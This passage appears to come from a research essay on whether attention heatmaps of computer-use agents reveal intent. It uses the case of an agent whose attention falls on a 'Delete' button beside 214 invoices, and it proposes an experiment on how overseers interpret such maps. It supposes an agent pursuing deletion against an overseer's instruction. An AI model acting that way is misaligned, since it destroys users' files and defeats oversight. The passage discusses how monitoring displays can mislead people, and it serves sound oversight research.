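The map partly supports the processing claim. It shows that some attention heads gave weight to that part of the screen, but the patch could be an attention sink, and the model may not have recognised the word. A developer could test for a sink by giving the model an unrelated instruction, such as sorting the files by date. If the button stays just as red, the colour probably has little to do with deletion. The developer could also give the model the screenshot alone and ask what the button says.

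Influence is harder to establish, because it covers both what the agent will click and why. The target can be among the reddest areas even when the agent clicks elsewhere. On one set of professional software screens, Liu and colleagues found that the five strongest areas in the best layer included the correct target 93.5% of the time, but the model clicked correctly only 53.1% of the time. The strongest areas do have some effect. When the researchers increased attention on the areas around the target, accuracy rose by up to 2.2 percentage points, while the same increase on random areas barely changed accuracy or lowered it.

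Liu and colleagues' method also suggests an innocent explanation for the red button. Their maps show which parts of the screen respond to the words of the instruction. The overseer's instruction contains the word "delete", so such a map might light up the button because the overseer told the agent not to use it.

The model that Zhou and colleagues trained is an exception because it clicks where its combined attention is strongest. *V2P* (2025) describes an earlier method that also selects the most attended patch. If the overseer's agent works this way and the display shows the same combined weights, red on "Delete" is direct evidence of where the next click will go. With other agents, the overseer should look at the proposed action, which the software can show before carrying it out.

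Even a correct prediction of an agent's click doesn't explain why the agent made it. Many agents receive a hidden text description of the page as well as a screenshot, and the two can disagree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, changed the hidden label of a button or other item but not the screenshot. Seven models read the item correctly from the screenshot alone 85% to 93% of the time. When the screenshot and the hidden text conflicted, they gave the answer from the text 41% to 79% of the time. Two people who checked a sample and saw both sources gave the answer from the text only 3% of the time.

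The hidden text might label the red button "Archive". The agent could then click "Delete" while trying to follow the instruction with the information it has. A map over the screenshot can't reveal this, because the hidden text isn't in the picture. Gradient scores might not help either. In one model, the picture's share of the total score was about the same when the answer followed the hidden text (0.028) as when it followed the picture (0.034).

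Zhang and colleagues used masking to find the cause. When they blanked out the conflicting words in the hidden text, one model's answer changed back to what the picture showed in 63% of the cases where it had followed the text. Blanking out the same number of random words did this in only 3% of cases. A developer could test the delete button the same way, by changing its appearance and its hidden label separately and comparing each result with the effect of changing an unrelated button. Removing the button from both sources at once would be less informative, because an agent that can't find the button will naturally do something else.

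The map does not support the claim about purpose. An agent that aims to get rid of the invoices might produce this map, but so might one that is avoiding the "Delete" button, one that has mislabelled it, or one with an attention sink in that corner of the screen. To tell them apart, a developer could copy the folder, remove the button from the copy, and see whether the agent finds another way to delete the files, such as dragging them to the bin. The developer would have to repeat this with other folders and instructions, because a single attempt could be a mistake. If the agent kept finding new ways to get the same result, that would be good evidence of an aim by Dennett's test. The evidence would come from the agent's behaviour, and the developer would have used the map only to decide what to test.

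The overseer can stop the agent without settling any of this. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit oversight rule for each action it lists, including deletion, and a preview, confirmation or approval for high-impact actions. In this case, a warning that the next click will permanently delete 214 invoices would help the overseer more than the map.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested messages of this kind with 80 people, who made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's next action. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the actions that broke the user's rules. With a display that repeated the user's rule and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2%, but they also approved slightly fewer harmless actions (85.8%, against 91.7% with the ordinary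 prompt). Much of the improvement came from having more information. People who saw the same facts in a chronological list approved 32.5% of the rule-breaking actions, and the difference between the two displays could be due to chance.

### An experiment to test whether people read attention maps as gaze

The delete button would also suit an experiment on the main question. Every participant would see the same screen, with a red patch on "Delete", and would learn that somebody or something was working through a shared folder. The experimenter would then give each person one of four explanations of the colours, chosen at random: they show where the colleague using the computer was looking, they show the attention weights of the AI agent using it, they show how much each part of the screen affected the agent's next action, or a program placed them at random.

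These explanations also change who people think is using the computer, which could itself affect their answers, since people may expect a colleague to have plans whatever the colours show. The experimenter should therefore tell half of the random-marks group that a colleague is using the computer and the other half that an AI agent is. The effect of the gaze label is then the difference between the gaze group and the half told about a colleague. Each of the two groups given a model label should be compared with the half told about an agent.

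Half of each group would see a still heatmap. The other half would see the patches appear one after another over five seconds until they formed the same picture. The order would be the same for every label, so the movement alone could not cause a difference between labels.

The most open questions should come first. Before the colours appear, participants say what they would click next. They then describe in their own words what they think the coloured picture shows, before anyone mentions goals or intentions. Two people who don't know the labels sort these descriptions into claims about location, processing, influence and purpose. "It's looking at Delete" would not count as a purpose claim, because it may be shorthand.

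The experimenter next asks a question about masking: what would have happened if the "Delete" button had been missing? Participants can answer that the next action would have been the same, that it would have been different, that the colleague or agent would have tried to delete the files another way, or that they can't tell from the picture. Only the third answer implies a purpose. If the heatmap comes from a real agent's attention weights, the experimenter can also remove the button, run the agent again and check whether the participants who had the true label were right.

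Last, participants decide whether to stop the colleague or agent or let them continue. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a similar task, in which people watched an agent and could approve or veto its actions. One screen isn't enough to judge these decisions, so participants would then see eleven more under the same label. Half of the twelve actions would break a stated rule and half would be harmless, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, because someone who stops everything would otherwise look like a perfect overseer. Like theirs, the analysis should allow for differences between people and between screens rather than treat every decision as independent.

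Participants should rate their confidence too. Hossain and colleagues report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that displays which helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence. A heatmap that made people more confident without improving their decisions would be a problem even if nobody read it as the model's intention.

Two additions would help distinguish the theories. Half of the participants would read that the colleague or agent had been told to free up storage space, which supplies a goal but no information about minds. At the end, all participants would say whether they think the colleague or agent has a mind. The next table gives each theory's predicted result. A "purpose answer" is either a purpose claim in the free description or the third answer to the masking question.

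| Theory | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to gaze is enough | Purpose answers are about as common for random marks as for gaze, and more common when the patches appear in sequence | Far fewer purpose answers for random marks |
| Viewers must believe in a mind | The model's maps lead to purpose answers mainly among people who think the model has a mind | People who deny that it has a mind give purpose answers just as often |
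| Viewers must believe in a goal | Stating the goal adds more purpose answers for the model's maps than for random marks, whatever people think about its mind | Stating the goal has no effect, or works only on people who think the model has a mind |
| Viewers project their own reasons | People explain the red by what they would have clicked themselves, but few expect another attempt to delete the files | The explanations have no connection with people's own choices |

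The theories differ less clearly in what they predict about the decision to stop the agent. If resemblance is enough, people should stop the agent about as often whether they think the marks are random or think they show its attention. If a belief in a mind or a goal matters, the attention label should lead people who hold that belief to stop the agent more often, at least when deletion would break the rule. If people project, those who would have clicked "Delete" themselves should be the most willing to let the agent continue. But people can also stop an agent just because a red "Delete" button looks alarming. The decisions would therefore show whether a label has practical effects, and the other answers would help explain why.

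If people read attention maps as they read gaze, the attention label should raise purpose answers above its random control by about as much as the gaze label does. If neither label has an effect, people aren't reading intention into gaze on this task, so there is no such reading to carry over to attention maps. If the attention label has a larger effect than the label about influence on the next action, the word "attention" may be part of the cause.

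Suppose 30% of viewers give a purpose answer for random marks on the agent's screen and 45% do so for its attention weights. Detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, takes about 160 people per group, or about 800 across the five groups, counting the two kinds of random marks separately. Testing whether the effect depends on movement, the stated goal or beliefs about minds would take considerably more. The experimenter should also decide in advance how small a difference between gaze and attention counts as "about as much", because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two are equal.

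The same materials could then test the design suggestions. Every display would have the same attention label, but one group would see the ordinary heatmap, another the heatmap with a full caption, another bars instead of a heatmap, and another the heatmap with the results of masking beside it. A good display should lead people to give fewer answers that attribute a purpose the agent's behaviour doesn't support, without making them worse at stopping actions that break the rules.
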